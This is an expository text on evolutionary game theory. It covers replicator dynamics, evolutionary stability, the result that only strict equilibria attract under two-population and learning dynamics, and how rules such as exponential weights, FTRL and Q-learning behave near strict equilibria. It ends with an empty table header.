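A strategy p that meets both conditions is evolutionarily stable. The first condition makes p a Nash equilibrium. The second applies only to invaders that do as well against p as p itself does, and requires them to do worse than p against other invaders.

A strict equilibrium p is always evolutionarily stable, because every invader does worse against p than p does, so the second condition never applies. In Hawk-Dove, every strategy earns 1/2 against the half-half mix, so the mix's stability depends on the second condition. If the invader plays hawk with probability h, p·Aq − q·Aq equals 2(h − 1/2)², which is positive for every h other than 1/2. The mix is therefore evolutionarily stable but not strict.

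Hofbauer, Peter Schuster and Sigmund proved in 1979 that every evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable under the one-population replicator equation. Their proof follows a single quantity, the product V of the shares xᵢ, each raised to the power pᵢ. V is largest when x = p. Its logarithm changes at the rate

d/dt ln V = Σᵢ pᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = p·Ax − x·Ax,

so V rises whenever p would earn more against the current population than the population earns on average. Near an evolutionarily stable strategy this is always so. Any state x close to p is a mixture of p and a small amount of some other strategy q. Since q's share is too small for a successful invasion, p earns more than q against x. It therefore also earns more than x, which is a mixture of the two. (The argument needs one invasion threshold that works for every direction away from p, and for finitely many strategies there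 is one.) V keeps rising, and x converges to p. If p uses every strategy, the inequality holds at all states, and p attracts every start at which all strategies are present.

For a strict equilibrium, V is the share of the equilibrium strategy. The steady rise of that share also keeps play near the equilibrium in the two-population proof.

### Rock-paper-scissors

With two strategies, the implication also runs the other way, as Cressman and Apaloo (2016) note in their handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory*. With three it does not, and the counterexamples come from rock-paper-scissors. Let draws pay 0, and let the size of each win and loss vary, with all the a's and b's positive:

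| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −a₂ | b₃ |
| **Paper** | b₁ | 0 | −a₃ |
| **Scissors** | −a₁ | b₂ | 0 |

There is one equilibrium, and it is interior. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that Christopher Zeeman proved in 1980, in which the behavior of play depends only on the sign of the determinant of this matrix. The determinant is

b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃,

the product of the wins minus the product of the losses. If it is positive, the equilibrium attracts every start with all three strategies in use. If it is zero, play moves in closed orbits around the equilibrium. If it is negative, play spirals outward and approaches the boundary, where strategies come close to extinction in turn.

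The reason is easy to see when every win pays b and every loss costs 1. The replicator equation then gives

d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (b − 1)[1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)].

The term in square brackets is positive except when all three shares are equal. So the product of the shares rises to its maximum if b is above 1, stays constant if b is 1, and falls towards zero if b is below 1.

The theorem assumes that draws have payoff 0. If they don't, we first have to subtract a constant from each column of the matrix to make them 0, which leaves the replicator equation unchanged. For example, rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss has determinant 9, which would suggest attraction. But subtracting 1 from every entry gives the standard zero-sum game, which has determinant 0 and closed orbits.

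Suppose instead that a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3, a₃ = 1 and b₁ = 2, b₂ = 2, b₃ = 4. The determinant is 16 − 3 = 13, so the equilibrium, which gives each strategy a share of one third, attracts all interior play, but it is not evolutionarily stable. An invader that plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third earns 1/3 against the equilibrium mix, as every strategy does. Against another such invader it earns 6/9, while the equilibrium mix earns 5/9. The second condition for evolutionary stability therefore fails, and a few such invaders would spread in a population whose members all play the equilibrium mix.

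The two facts are compatible because they concern different populations. In one, the invaders randomize and their descendants inherit the whole mixture, so the population can only move along the line between two mixtures. In the ordinary replicator equation, each member plays one pure strategy, and the shares can move in any direction. V falls during part of each turn around the equilibrium and rises during the rest, but a full turn near the equilibrium ends closer to it than it began. The equilibrium therefore attracts without meeting the condition for evolutionary stability, which is that V rise all the time.

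Attraction to a mix also depends more on the details of the model than attraction to a strict equilibrium does. It is fairly robust in continuous time. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that an evolutionarily stable strategy attracts under several families of rules, including best-response dynamics, provided that unused strategies earn strictly less than those in use. Attraction can fail in discrete time. Cressman and Apaloo consider Maynard Smith's version of the equation, in which each generation multiplies a strategy's share by its payoff divided by the average payoff. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1 − ε for a draw, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The equal mix is evolutionarily stable and attracts in continuous time. In discrete time it is unstable for every such ε, because each step moves in a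 straight line where the continuous path curves, and so lands too far out. With ε = 1/2, small deviations grow by about 6% per generation. A strict equilibrium still attracts in discrete time if payoffs are positive, because close to it each generation multiplies the ratio of a rival's share to the equilibrium strategy's share by a number below 1.

### Hawk-Dove with two populations

Give each side of the Hawk-Dove contest its own population, with shares x and y of hawks. Members of one population meet only members of the other, so

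dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Both populations playing half hawk and half dove is still an equilibrium. For small deviations u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, the equations become

du/dt ≈ −v/2, dv/dt ≈ −u/2.

The sum u + v shrinks at rate 1/2, but the difference u − v grows at rate 1/2. The eigenvalues are −1/2 and +1/2, so the mix is now a saddle. Hawks now meet only members of the other population, so an excess of hawks in the first population hurts hawks in the second rather than in the first. The second population then moves toward dove, which gives hawks in the first an even greater advantage.

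Play ends at one of two strict equilibria, in which one population is all hawk and earns 2 while the other is all dove and earns 0. Every payoff gap at these equilibria is 1. The population that starts with more hawks becomes the hawks, since by the log-ratio identity

d/dt [ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(y/(1 − y))] = 2(x − y),

and so any initial lead grows. If the populations start with 51% and 49% hawks, they reach 99% and 1% after about 11 units of time. Only starts with exactly equal shares lead to the mix.

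This is less surprising if we list the second population's strategies in the opposite order, so that its first strategy is dove. Each side then does best by choosing the strategy with the same number as its opponent's, so the game is a coordination game like the stag hunt, with a saddle between two strict equilibria. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* uses this kind of matching more generally, splitting a two-role game into two one-population games, one for each payoff matrix. A pure profile whose two strategies have the same number attracts in the two-role game if and only if that strategy is a strict equilibrium in both one-population games.

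### Volume preservation

The mix in Hawk-Dove fails to attract for a reason that applies to every interior equilibrium of every game with separate populations. To see it, describe the state by the log-ratios uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₁) and vⱼ = ln(yⱼ/y₁). By the log-ratio identity,

duᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁, dvⱼ/dt = (Bᵀx)ⱼ − (Bᵀx)₁.

The right side of each population's equation depends only on the other population, so no coordinate affects its own velocity.

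As the points in a region move according to these equations, Liouville's formula gives the rate at which the region's volume changes. To compute this rate, we differentiate each coordinate's velocity with respect to that same coordinate, add up the derivatives, and integrate the sum over the region. Here every one of the derivatives is zero, so the volume never changes. The region may still stretch in one direction and thin out in another, as it does around the saddle in Hawk-Dove.

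Volume preservation rules out an asymptotically stable interior point. If there were one, all play starting in some small closed ball around it would converge to it. Each starting point in the ball would have a neighborhood from which play eventually enters a much smaller ball and stays near the center from then on. Finitely many of these neighborhoods cover the original ball, so by some common time the whole ball would have moved inside one of half the radius, and its volume would have shrunk.

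The argument fails at its first step in one population, because a strategy's payoff depends on the shares in its own population. With u = ln(x/(1 − x)), the one-population Hawk-Dove equation is du/dt = 1 − 2x. Since du/dt falls as u rises, intervals around the mixed equilibrium shrink.

The argument does not rule out strict equilibria, for a different reason. At a strict equilibrium the shares of all alternatives are zero, so their log-ratios are minus infinity. Near it, each log-ratio uᵢ falls at a nearly constant rate, the payoff gap gᵢ. In these coordinates, a region of starting points therefore moves off to infinity without changing volume, while the corresponding shares converge to the equilibrium.

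The same structure limits how an interior equilibrium can behave when it does not attract. Since the rates of change of u and v each depend only on the other variable, the eigenvalues of the linear approximation come in pairs, λ and −λ. If any eigenvalue has a nonzero real part, play moves away from the equilibrium in some direction. Otherwise all are imaginary, as in matching pennies, where play circles the equilibrium, which is neutrally stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjectured that an isolated interior equilibrium can be stable only if the players cannot both gain by deviating from it together. Games with this property have the same equilibria as some zero-sum game.

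### Partly mixed equilibria and ties

The volume argument does not apply directly to a partly mixed equilibrium, because some strategies are unused and at least one log-ratio is therefore infinite. But it does apply on the face of the state space where only the equilibrium's strategies are used. Play that starts on this face stays on it, because absent strategies stay absent, and the equilibrium is an interior equilibrium of the smaller game played there. By the volume argument, it does not attract all nearby play on the face, so it cannot attract all nearby play in the full game.

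This covers the case in which only one player mixes. The face then has log-ratios only for that player, and they stay constant because the other player's strategy is fixed and every strategy in the mixture earns the same payoff against it. Every point on the face is therefore a rest point.

Pure equilibria with ties fail to attract for a similar reason. They lie at the end of an edge of rest points, like the top-left equilibrium in the earlier game with a tie.

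Pure states that are not equilibria are unstable, by the folk theorem's fourth statement. That leaves only strict equilibria, which do attract, so a point is asymptotically stable under the two-population replicator equation if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. The proof works for any number of players, as long as the payoff to each of a player's strategies depends only on what the other players do.

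Eshel and Akin (1983) showed in *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions* that mixed equilibria are unstable, and Hofbauer and Sigmund cite them for the volume result. Samuelson and Zhang (1992) compared strictness with asymptotic stability for a wider class of selection rules in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*. In *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, Ritzberger and Weibull (1993) took it as known that virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under such rules, and studied which sets of states attract instead. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit the extension to more than two players to Ritzberger and Weibull's 1995 article of the same name. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) extended the volume argument to a large family of learning algorithms in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*.

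When ties prevent any single point from attracting, a strict equilibrium set may still attract. This is a set of equilibria that no player can leave by switching to another best reply. Balkenborg and Schlag's *On the Evolutionary Selection of Nash Equilibrium Components* shows that, for certain selection rules, every closed, connected, asymptotically stable set of rest points that contains a pure profile is a strict equilibrium set. Strict equilibrium sets are always made up of whole faces, because a player who is indifferent between two strategies is also indifferent between all mixtures of them.

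The Chain Store game, which Selten introduced in 1978, has a set of equilibria that fails this test. An entrant decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the monopolist earns 4. If it enters, the monopolist can accept, which gives each of them 2, or ruin the market, which gives both 0. Entering and accepting form a strict equilibrium. Staying out is also an equilibrium if the monopolist would ruin the market with probability 1/2 or more, since entering then earns the entrant at most 1. These deterrence equilibria fill only half an edge, not a whole face. At the end where the probability of ruin is exactly 1/2, entering is an equally good reply that leads out of the set.

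Let e be the share of entrants that enter and r the share of monopolists ready to ruin the market. The replicator equations are

de/dt = e(1 − e)(1 − 2r), dr/dt = −2e r(1 − r).

Threats to ruin the market don't reduce payoffs while nobody enters, but any entry makes them less common. If e is the share who enter and r the share who would ruin the market, the quantity (1 − e)²/(r(1 − r)) stays constant, so it determines where play ends. If 10% enter and 80% would ruin the market initially, entry dies out and the share of threats settles at about 73%. If 10% enter and only 60% would ruin the market, threats fall below one half before entry has died out. Entry then spreads, and play converges to entering and accepting. A deterrence equilibrium with r above 1/2 is therefore stable but does not attract, and the set of deterrence equilibria as a whole is not stable, because play that starts near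 its endpoint at r = 1/2 can leave for good.

### Which model fits two learners

The two-population equation describes two separate learners, even if they play a symmetric game and use the same rule, so no mixed equilibrium can attract the pair.

Identical learners that start from identical strategies are a fragile exception. They stay identical, so they follow the one-population equation and reach the half-half mix in Hawk-Dove. But near the mix, any difference between them grows exponentially at rate 1/2. A difference of one in a million becomes large after roughly 28 units of time, and one learner ends up playing Hawk and the other Dove.

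Self-play is different if a single learner plays both sides with one shared policy x. The policy then faces itself, strategy i earns (Ax)ᵢ, and the one-population equation applies. This requires that both sides have the same options and payoffs, that the policy not depend on which side it is playing, and that the learner take its opponent's current play as given when it updates. If the learner instead accounted for how changing its policy also changes its opponent's, it would maximize the average payoff. In Hawk-Dove this is 1 − 2x², where x is now the probability of playing hawk, so the learner would learn to always play dove.

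The requirement about sides matters even when the side has no effect on payoffs. Suppose chance makes one animal in a Hawk-Dove contest the owner of a territory and the other the intruder, and each can base its behavior on its role. There is still only one population, but playing hawk as owner and dove as intruder is now a strict equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that no mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable in a game like this, where the two players in an encounter always have different roles. Suppose p mixes hawk and dove as owner. Let q always play hawk as owner and otherwise behave like p. The two strategies earn the same against p. They also earn the same against q, because an owner only meets intruders, and q's intruders behave like p's. The second condition for evolutionary stability requires q to do worse than p against q, so p fails it. In the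 one-population game, a surplus of hawks corrects itself because hawks meet hawks, but here owners who play hawk too often never meet each other.

The same is true of a shared policy whose input includes which side it is playing. It effectively contains two strategies, one for each side. If the two adjust independently, Hofbauer and Sigmund's equations for the game with roles reduce to the two-population equations, except that the speeds may differ by constant factors.

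In an intermediate version of Hawk-Dove, a fraction s of each population's encounters are with its own members and the rest are with the other population. Near the half-half mix, the sum of the two populations' deviations from it still shrinks at rate 1/2, but their difference grows at rate (1 − 2s)/2. The mix therefore attracts if s is above 1/2 and is a saddle if s is below 1/2. Stability depends in the same way on how a learner divides its games between a copy of itself and a separate learner.

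In Cressman and Apaloo's biological example, two species each divide between two habitats, and an animal's fitness falls as either species crowds its habitat. An equilibrium with both species in both habitats can attract, roughly when crowding by an animal's own species matters more than crowding by the other. Sandholm points out that the equivalence with strict equilibrium holds only where payoffs do not depend on the choices of one's own population. Random matching between roles meets this condition, but many other models do not. In a model of road traffic, for example, each population consists of drivers who share an origin and destination, and a driver's delay depends on the routes taken by their own population as well as by others.

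## How learning algorithms behave near a strict equilibrium

The two-population replicator equation is an idealized model of two learners. Real learning algorithms proceed in rounds, often work from noisy or partial information, and may never stop experimenting. Nearly all of them still converge when they start close to a strict equilibrium, but they differ in how fast they approach it, how much noise they tolerate, and how close to it they settle.

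### From exponential weights to the replicator equation

Exponential weights is a rule for choosing repeatedly among the same strategies. The learner keeps a score Sᵢ for each strategy i and plays i with probability

xᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

After each round she adds γ(Ay)ᵢ to the score of strategy i, where (Ay)ᵢ is what i earns against the opponent's current strategy y. The step size γ determines how strongly she reacts to a single round. In terms of probabilities, the update multiplies each xᵢ by exp(γ(Ay)ᵢ) and then rescales them all so that they add up to 1:

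new xᵢ = xᵢ exp(γ(Ay)ᵢ) / Σₖ xₖ exp(γ(Ay)ₖ).

When γ is small, exp(γ(Ay)ᵢ) is close to 1 + γ(Ay)ᵢ. The numerator is then about xᵢ[1 + γ(Ay)ᵢ] and the denominator about 1 + γx·Ay, so to first order in γ

new xᵢ ≈ xᵢ + γxᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay].

If a round takes γ units of time, the change per unit of time approximately equals the right side of the replicator equation, and the approximation becomes exact as γ goes to zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm credit Aldo Rustichini with noting this link for a single learner.

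Near a strict equilibrium, the proof for the replicator equation carries over to exponential weights with any fixed step size γ, without the small-step approximation. Each round multiplies the ratio xᵢ/x₁ by exactly exp(−γ × lead), where the lead is the payoff advantage of strategy 1, the equilibrium strategy, over strategy i. Every lead is positive inside the box where strategy 1 is the only best reply for both players, so these ratios shrink every round and play stays in the box.

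Outside the box, the step size can change the outcome. In the stag hunt, if 90% of one population and 60% of the other start out hunting stag, the replicator equation takes both populations to all stag. Two learners who start with these probabilities and use exponential weights with step size γ = 1 also end up hunting stag. With γ = 5, the first learner's probability of hunting stag drops from 90% to 31% in one round, the second learner overreacts to that drop in the next round, and both end up hunting hare.

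### Regret and follow the regularized leader

Computer scientists usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A rule is called no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponents do.

For the replicator equation a bound on regret follows in one line. Since d/dt ln xᵢ is strategy i's payoff minus the learner's own average payoff, integrating from 0 to T gives

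total payoff of i − learner's total payoff = ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0) ≤ −ln xᵢ(0).

A learner who starts with equal probabilities on n strategies therefore never has regret above ln n, however the opponent plays. The guarantee is weaker in discrete rounds. Flokas and colleagues note that exponential weights can keep regret to the order of √T after T rounds, which is the best possible against arbitrary opponents.

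We can infer little about current play from low regret alone. If nobody has regret, the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain on average by committing to one strategy in advance. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) point out in *Survival of the strictest* that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do. We therefore have to study particular learning rules to find out where play goes.

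Exponential weights belongs to a family called follow the regularized leader, or FTRL. A learner in this family accumulates scores as before and plays the mixed strategy x that maximizes

Σᵢ xᵢSᵢ − h(x),

where h is a convex penalty. Without the penalty she would put everything on the strategy with the highest score. The penalty makes her spread her bets. With the entropy penalty Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the maximum lies where Sᵢ − ln xᵢ is the same for every strategy, so xᵢ is proportional to exp(Sᵢ), which is exponential weights. With the quadratic penalty ½Σᵢ xᵢ², she plays the mixed strategy closest to the vector of scores.

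The two penalties differ most at the edge of the strategy space. The slope of the entropy penalty becomes infinite as a probability goes to zero, so exponential weights always gives every strategy a positive probability. The slope of the quadratic penalty stays finite, so a strategy whose score falls far enough behind gets probability zero.

This difference determines how fast play converges. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperation's score falls behind defection's by 1 per unit of continuous time. The table shows how play changes for a learner who starts by cooperating with probability one half, under four of the penalties that Mertikopoulos and Sandholm consider.

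| Penalty | Time until cooperation falls to 1% | Time until 0.01% | Late decay of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, ½Σxᵢ² | 0.98 | 1.00 | zero from time 1 on |
| Entropy, Σxᵢ ln xᵢ | 4.6 | 9.2 | exp(−t) |
| Square root, 4Σ(xᵢ − √xᵢ) | 18 | 198 | 4/t² |
| Logarithmic, −Σ ln xᵢ | 99 | 9,999 | 1/t |

Halving any of these penalties doubles the speed of decay, so comparing single entries means little. The form of the decay does not depend on the penalty's scale. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that near any strict equilibrium, including this one, the penalty's slope at zero determines whether an alternative strategy disappears in finite time.

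### Other learning rules

Several rules that look quite different from exponential weights also lead to the replicator equation or to something close to it. In Cross's reinforcement rule, a learner who plays strategy i and earns a payoff u between 0 and 1 closes a fraction u of the gap between xᵢ and 1, and shrinks all her other probabilities by the same fraction. She needs no scores and no information about strategies she did not play. Her probability of playing i rises by u(1 − xᵢ) when she plays i and falls by uxᵢ when she plays something else, so on average it changes by

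xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)(Ay)ᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ(Ay)ⱼ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],

where the sum on the left runs over the strategies other than i. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin made this connection in 1997. The rule of Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, in which a strategy's score grows only when the learner plays it and probabilities are proportional to scores, gives the same equation up to a factor that changes the speed.

Gradient ascent changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the learner's expected payoff fastest. That direction is the vector of payoffs, corrected so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Strategy i's probability therefore changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of the strategies in use. Unlike in the replicator dynamics, this rate is not multiplied by xᵢ, so a rare strategy can grow as fast as a common one. FTRL with the quadratic penalty moves in the same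 way as long as the set of strategies in use doesn't change.

The two versions differ at the boundary, where some strategies have probability zero. A learner who keeps scores remembers how far a dropped strategy has fallen behind, while one who only adjusts her current probabilities does not and may take it up again too soon. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that the version with scores eliminates every strictly dominated strategy, while in the other version such strategies can survive in some games.

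In fictitious play, each player plays a best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. This is FTRL without a penalty, because in a two-player game a strategy's accumulated payoff divided by elapsed time is its payoff against that average. Once both averages lie in the box around a strict equilibrium, both players use their equilibrium strategies from then on, and the distance of the averages from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

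Q-learning with softmax exploration keeps an estimate Qᵢ of each strategy's payoff and moves it a little towards each new observation. The learner plays i with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much she explores. If all the estimates adjust at the same average rate, then for small steps

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = [(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ⱼ]/τ − ln(xᵢ/xⱼ).

The first term is the log-ratio identity with a different speed. The second pulls the probabilities back towards equality because old observations lose weight over time.

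### How far the theorem extends

In *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm (2012) shows that every strict equilibrium is stable under a condition that covers many population models. The condition requires only that the rates of change dxᵢ/dt correlate positively with the payoffs across strategies, and that near the equilibrium this correlation stay above some fixed positive number whenever the population is moving. The equilibrium is also attracting if there are no other rest points nearby.

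The proof follows the quantity

L = Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ,

the average payoff gap of the strategies in use, which is zero only at the equilibrium. Positive correlation means that the population moves, on balance, towards strategies with higher payoffs. Close to the equilibrium those payoffs are nearly the equilibrium payoffs, so movement towards them lowers L. The correlation has to stay above a fixed number because otherwise the small difference between current and equilibrium payoffs could reverse the conclusion.

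This condition is weaker than the one used in the proof for the replicator equation, because it allows the equilibrium strategy to lose users temporarily. Suppose there are two alternatives, with gaps of 0.1 and 10. If 1% of the population switches from the equilibrium strategy to the first alternative while another 1% switches from the second alternative to the first, L still falls by 0.098. Sandholm shows that three large families of models meet the condition near every strict equilibrium. In one, agents imitate others and more successful strategies grow faster, as in the replicator equation. In another, agents switch to strategies that earn more than the population average. In the third, agents switch to an alternative if it earns more than their current strategy. With several populations, the condition must hold in each.

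Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under every FTRL rule in continuous time. Each player may use a different penalty. For example, if one player uses exponential weights and another uses the quadratic penalty, they still converge to a strict equilibrium when they start near it.

Flokas and colleagues prove the converse, that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL. They assume that every unused strategy earns strictly less at equilibrium than those in use, which is true in almost all games. The volume argument, applied to the scores, rules out interior equilibria. Partly mixed equilibria need an extra step under the quadratic penalty, because strategies can enter and leave use. They show that if play starts near enough to a stable equilibrium of this type, the strategies unused at equilibrium drop out within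 a finite time, after which the volume argument applies to the smaller game that remains.

### Learning from actual play

These theorems assume that learners know exactly what each strategy earns on average against the opponent's current mixed strategy. In practice, an opponent plays one strategy per round, and a learner may see only her own payoff. Giannou and colleagues extend the equivalence to FTRL in discrete rounds under both limitations.

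With the fuller feedback, the learner finds out after each round what each of her strategies would have earned against the opponent's actual choice, much as a commuter with a navigation app can compare routes. With payoff-only feedback, called bandit feedback in the learning literature, she has to estimate the payoffs of the strategies she didn't play. She divides the payoff she received by the probability of the strategy she played, and counts zero for the others. If she plays a strategy 1% of the time and it earns 2, she credits it with 200 each time she plays it. The estimate is right on average but varies greatly from round to round.

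To limit this variation, she follows the FTRL strategy with probability 1 − εₙ in round n and otherwise picks a strategy at random. This exploration keeps the variance of her estimates at most of order 1/εₙ, but it also introduces a systematic error of order εₙ, because players no longer use exactly the strategies they have learned.

Giannou and colleagues prove that, in almost all games, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with probability as close to 1 as desired if and only if it is strict. The probability can't be exactly 1, because a run of misleading observations can always carry play away. The step sizes γₙ must be small enough and add up to infinity, so that learning does not stall. They must also meet these conditions:

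| Feedback | Step sizes γₙ | Exploration rates εₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of all strategies against the opponent's choice | Σγₙ² finite | none needed |
| Own payoff only | Σγₙ²/εₙ finite | εₙ → 0 and Σγₙεₙ finite |

The first sum in the bottom row limits the accumulated variance, and the second limits the accumulated systematic error. Both are finite if γₙ shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/3) and εₙ slightly faster than n^(−1/3). Convergence is slow on this schedule. If εₙ were exactly n^(−1/3), a learner would still be exploring in 1% of rounds after a million rounds.

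These conditions are sufficient, but exponential weights with the fuller feedback does not need the shrinking steps. With a fixed step size, the score differences near a strict equilibrium behave like a random walk with a downward drift, which is unlikely ever to climb back if it starts low enough.

The volume argument doesn't apply when play moves randomly, so the proof that mixed equilibria aren't stable is different. At a mixed equilibrium, two strategies that are both in use can get different payoffs in a given round, depending on what the opponent does. That difference shifts the learner's probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to the step size, so play isn't guaranteed to stay in a neighborhood smaller than this shift. The argument rules out staying arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that play moves far away.

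### Shocks to growth and errors of observation

Randomness can undo a strict equilibrium if it affects the growth of whole populations. Imhof (2005), in *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, analyzes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris in which the users of each strategy suffer common random shocks, as the members of a species might from the weather. If Zᵢ is the number of individuals using strategy i, then

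dZᵢ = Zᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ],

where Wᵢ is a continuous random walk and σᵢ the size of the shocks.

Shocks of this kind lower long-run growth even when they average out to zero. If good and bad years are equally common, a population that doubles in good years and halves in bad ones grows by an average of 25% a year, but a good year followed by a bad one leaves it where it started. In Imhof's model, the logarithm of Zᵢ grows at the average rate (Ax)ᵢ − σᵢ²/2, so the shocks reduce each strategy's growth rate by half their variance.

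In the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns 1 more than cooperation. If the variance of the defectors' shocks exceeds that of the cooperators' by more than 2, the penalty outweighs this advantage and the defectors' numbers grow more slowly in the long run. Defection then dies out with probability 1 from every start that includes both strategies, even though all-defect is a strict equilibrium in the payoffs. Imhof also proves that a strict equilibrium keeps attracting nearby play, with probability close to 1, if every payoff gap is larger than the variance σ² of the shocks to the equilibrium strategy. This condition is stricter than necessary in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection takes over whenever the defectors' variance minus the cooperators' is below 2.

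A learner who observes her payoffs with error faces a different situation. Under exponential weights her scores follow

dSᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ.

Equal errors in opposite directions cancel when observed payoffs are summed, so there is no variance penalty. Near a strict equilibrium, an alternative's score falls behind in proportion to time, while the accumulated error grows only with the square root of time. *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, by Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), shows that strict equilibria remain stable and attracting with high probability for a broad class of such rules, however large the errors are and even if they are correlated. The model with noise in growth and the model with noise in observation both reduce to the replicator equation when the noise is removed, so the equation can't be used to tell them apart.

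Large errors still reduce the chance of convergence from a given start. In the prisoner's dilemma, let s² be the variance per unit of time of the error in the difference between the two scores. The probability that the odds of cooperation ever rise to K times their initial value is K^(−2/s²). For a tenfold rise, this is 10% if s² is 2 and 79% if s² is 20. In both cases learning still converges to defection, but in the stag hunt a tenfold rise in the odds of hunting hare could move two stag hunters into the basin of attraction of the hare equilibrium.

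### Exploration that never stops

A learner who never stops exploring comes to rest near the equilibrium instead of at it. For Q-learning, setting the rate of change to zero gives

ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = [(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ⱼ]/τ.

Near a strict equilibrium, a strategy with payoff gap g keeps a share of roughly exp(−g/τ), where τ is the temperature. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner still cooperates 0.67% of the time at τ = 0.2 and less than 0.005% of the time at τ = 0.1.

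Each player's exploration also changes what the other should do. In the stag hunt, an opponent who sometimes hunts hare makes stag less attractive, so at temperature 0.2 two learners near all-stag settle at 0.78% hare, although the payoff gap is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above a temperature of about 0.28, this resting point disappears while the one near the hare equilibrium, where the payoff gap is 3, remains, so both learners end up hunting hare almost all the time from any start.

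A fixed exploration rate has a similar effect. If each player picks at random between stag and hare in a fraction ε of rounds, a player who otherwise always hunts stag does so with probability 1 − ε/2. Stag is the best reply as long as this probability is above 3/4, so if ε is below 1/2, the equilibrium still exists but is slightly shifted. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply at any exploration rate.

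### A rule that moves away from a strict equilibrium

A recent variant of the replicator equation moves away from some strict equilibria even without noise or exploration. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) study it in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*. An agent plans by simulating her own choice and her opponent's, and updates both before anyone acts. She treats each of her strategies as a hypothesis about the opponent, and interprets the payoffs in its row as expected counts of the opponent's actions. The score of strategy i is then the log-likelihood Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln yⱼ, instead of the expected payoff Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ used in the standard equation.

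Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a row with larger payoffs gets a lower score. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperation's score exceeds defection's by −ln[y(1 − y)], where y is the opponent's probability of cooperating. This gap is at least ln 4 (about 1.39) and grows without limit as the opponent approaches pure defection. Play therefore moves away from the strict equilibrium and converges to mutual cooperation. The effect isn't specific to cooperation, since the same rule leads to mutual defection in a game where cooperating is the dominant strategy.

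Among games with two strategies per player, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find this change of outcome only where some player has a strictly or weakly dominant strategy. In the stag hunt, both strict equilibria still attract, but the boundary between them moves. With the payoffs used here, a player becomes more likely to hunt stag only if the opponent does so with probability above about 32%, compared with 75% under the standard equation.

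The rule does not contradict the theorems above, because they all require strategies with higher expected payoffs to do better, and under this rule such strategies can do worse. The Bayesian interpretation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leaves out part of the full likelihood of a set of counts, a factor for the number of orders in which the counts can occur. They show that with this factor included, adding the same amount to every payoff can make the reversal fail in part of the state space, although it does not change the players' incentives.

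### Why convergence here is a minimum demand

Many learning rules pass this test because learning near a strict equilibrium is easy. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* against treating other learners as a fixed environment, which is correct only while they are not learning. Near a strict equilibrium the error is harmless, because each player's best reply stays the same by a clear margin even while the opponents learn. Each player who moves towards their best reply also makes the others' best replies less likely to change. A rule that can find the best of several options in a fixed environment will therefore usually pass, provided its early mistakes are small enough to keep play inside the box.

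If a learning rule fails to converge to a strict equilibrium from nearby, this indicates that it explores too much for the size of the payoff gap, lets shocks compound, or optimises something other than expected payoff. Convergence is much weaker evidence about a rule, because even one that does not use payoffs and shifts play towards whatever strategy it already uses most will converge from nearby to every strict equilibrium, and to every other pure profile.

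Cross's rule with a fixed step size has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are divided by 10, so that mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 0.3. If two learners each start out cooperating with probability 99.9%, every round of mutual cooperation reduces their probability of defecting by 30%. The chance that either of them ever defects is at most 2 × 0.001/0.3, or about 0.7%, so they will almost certainly cooperate forever, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooperation would die out under the replicator equation, but that equation describes only the learners' average movement over a limited period.

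| Question | Can the base case answer it? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
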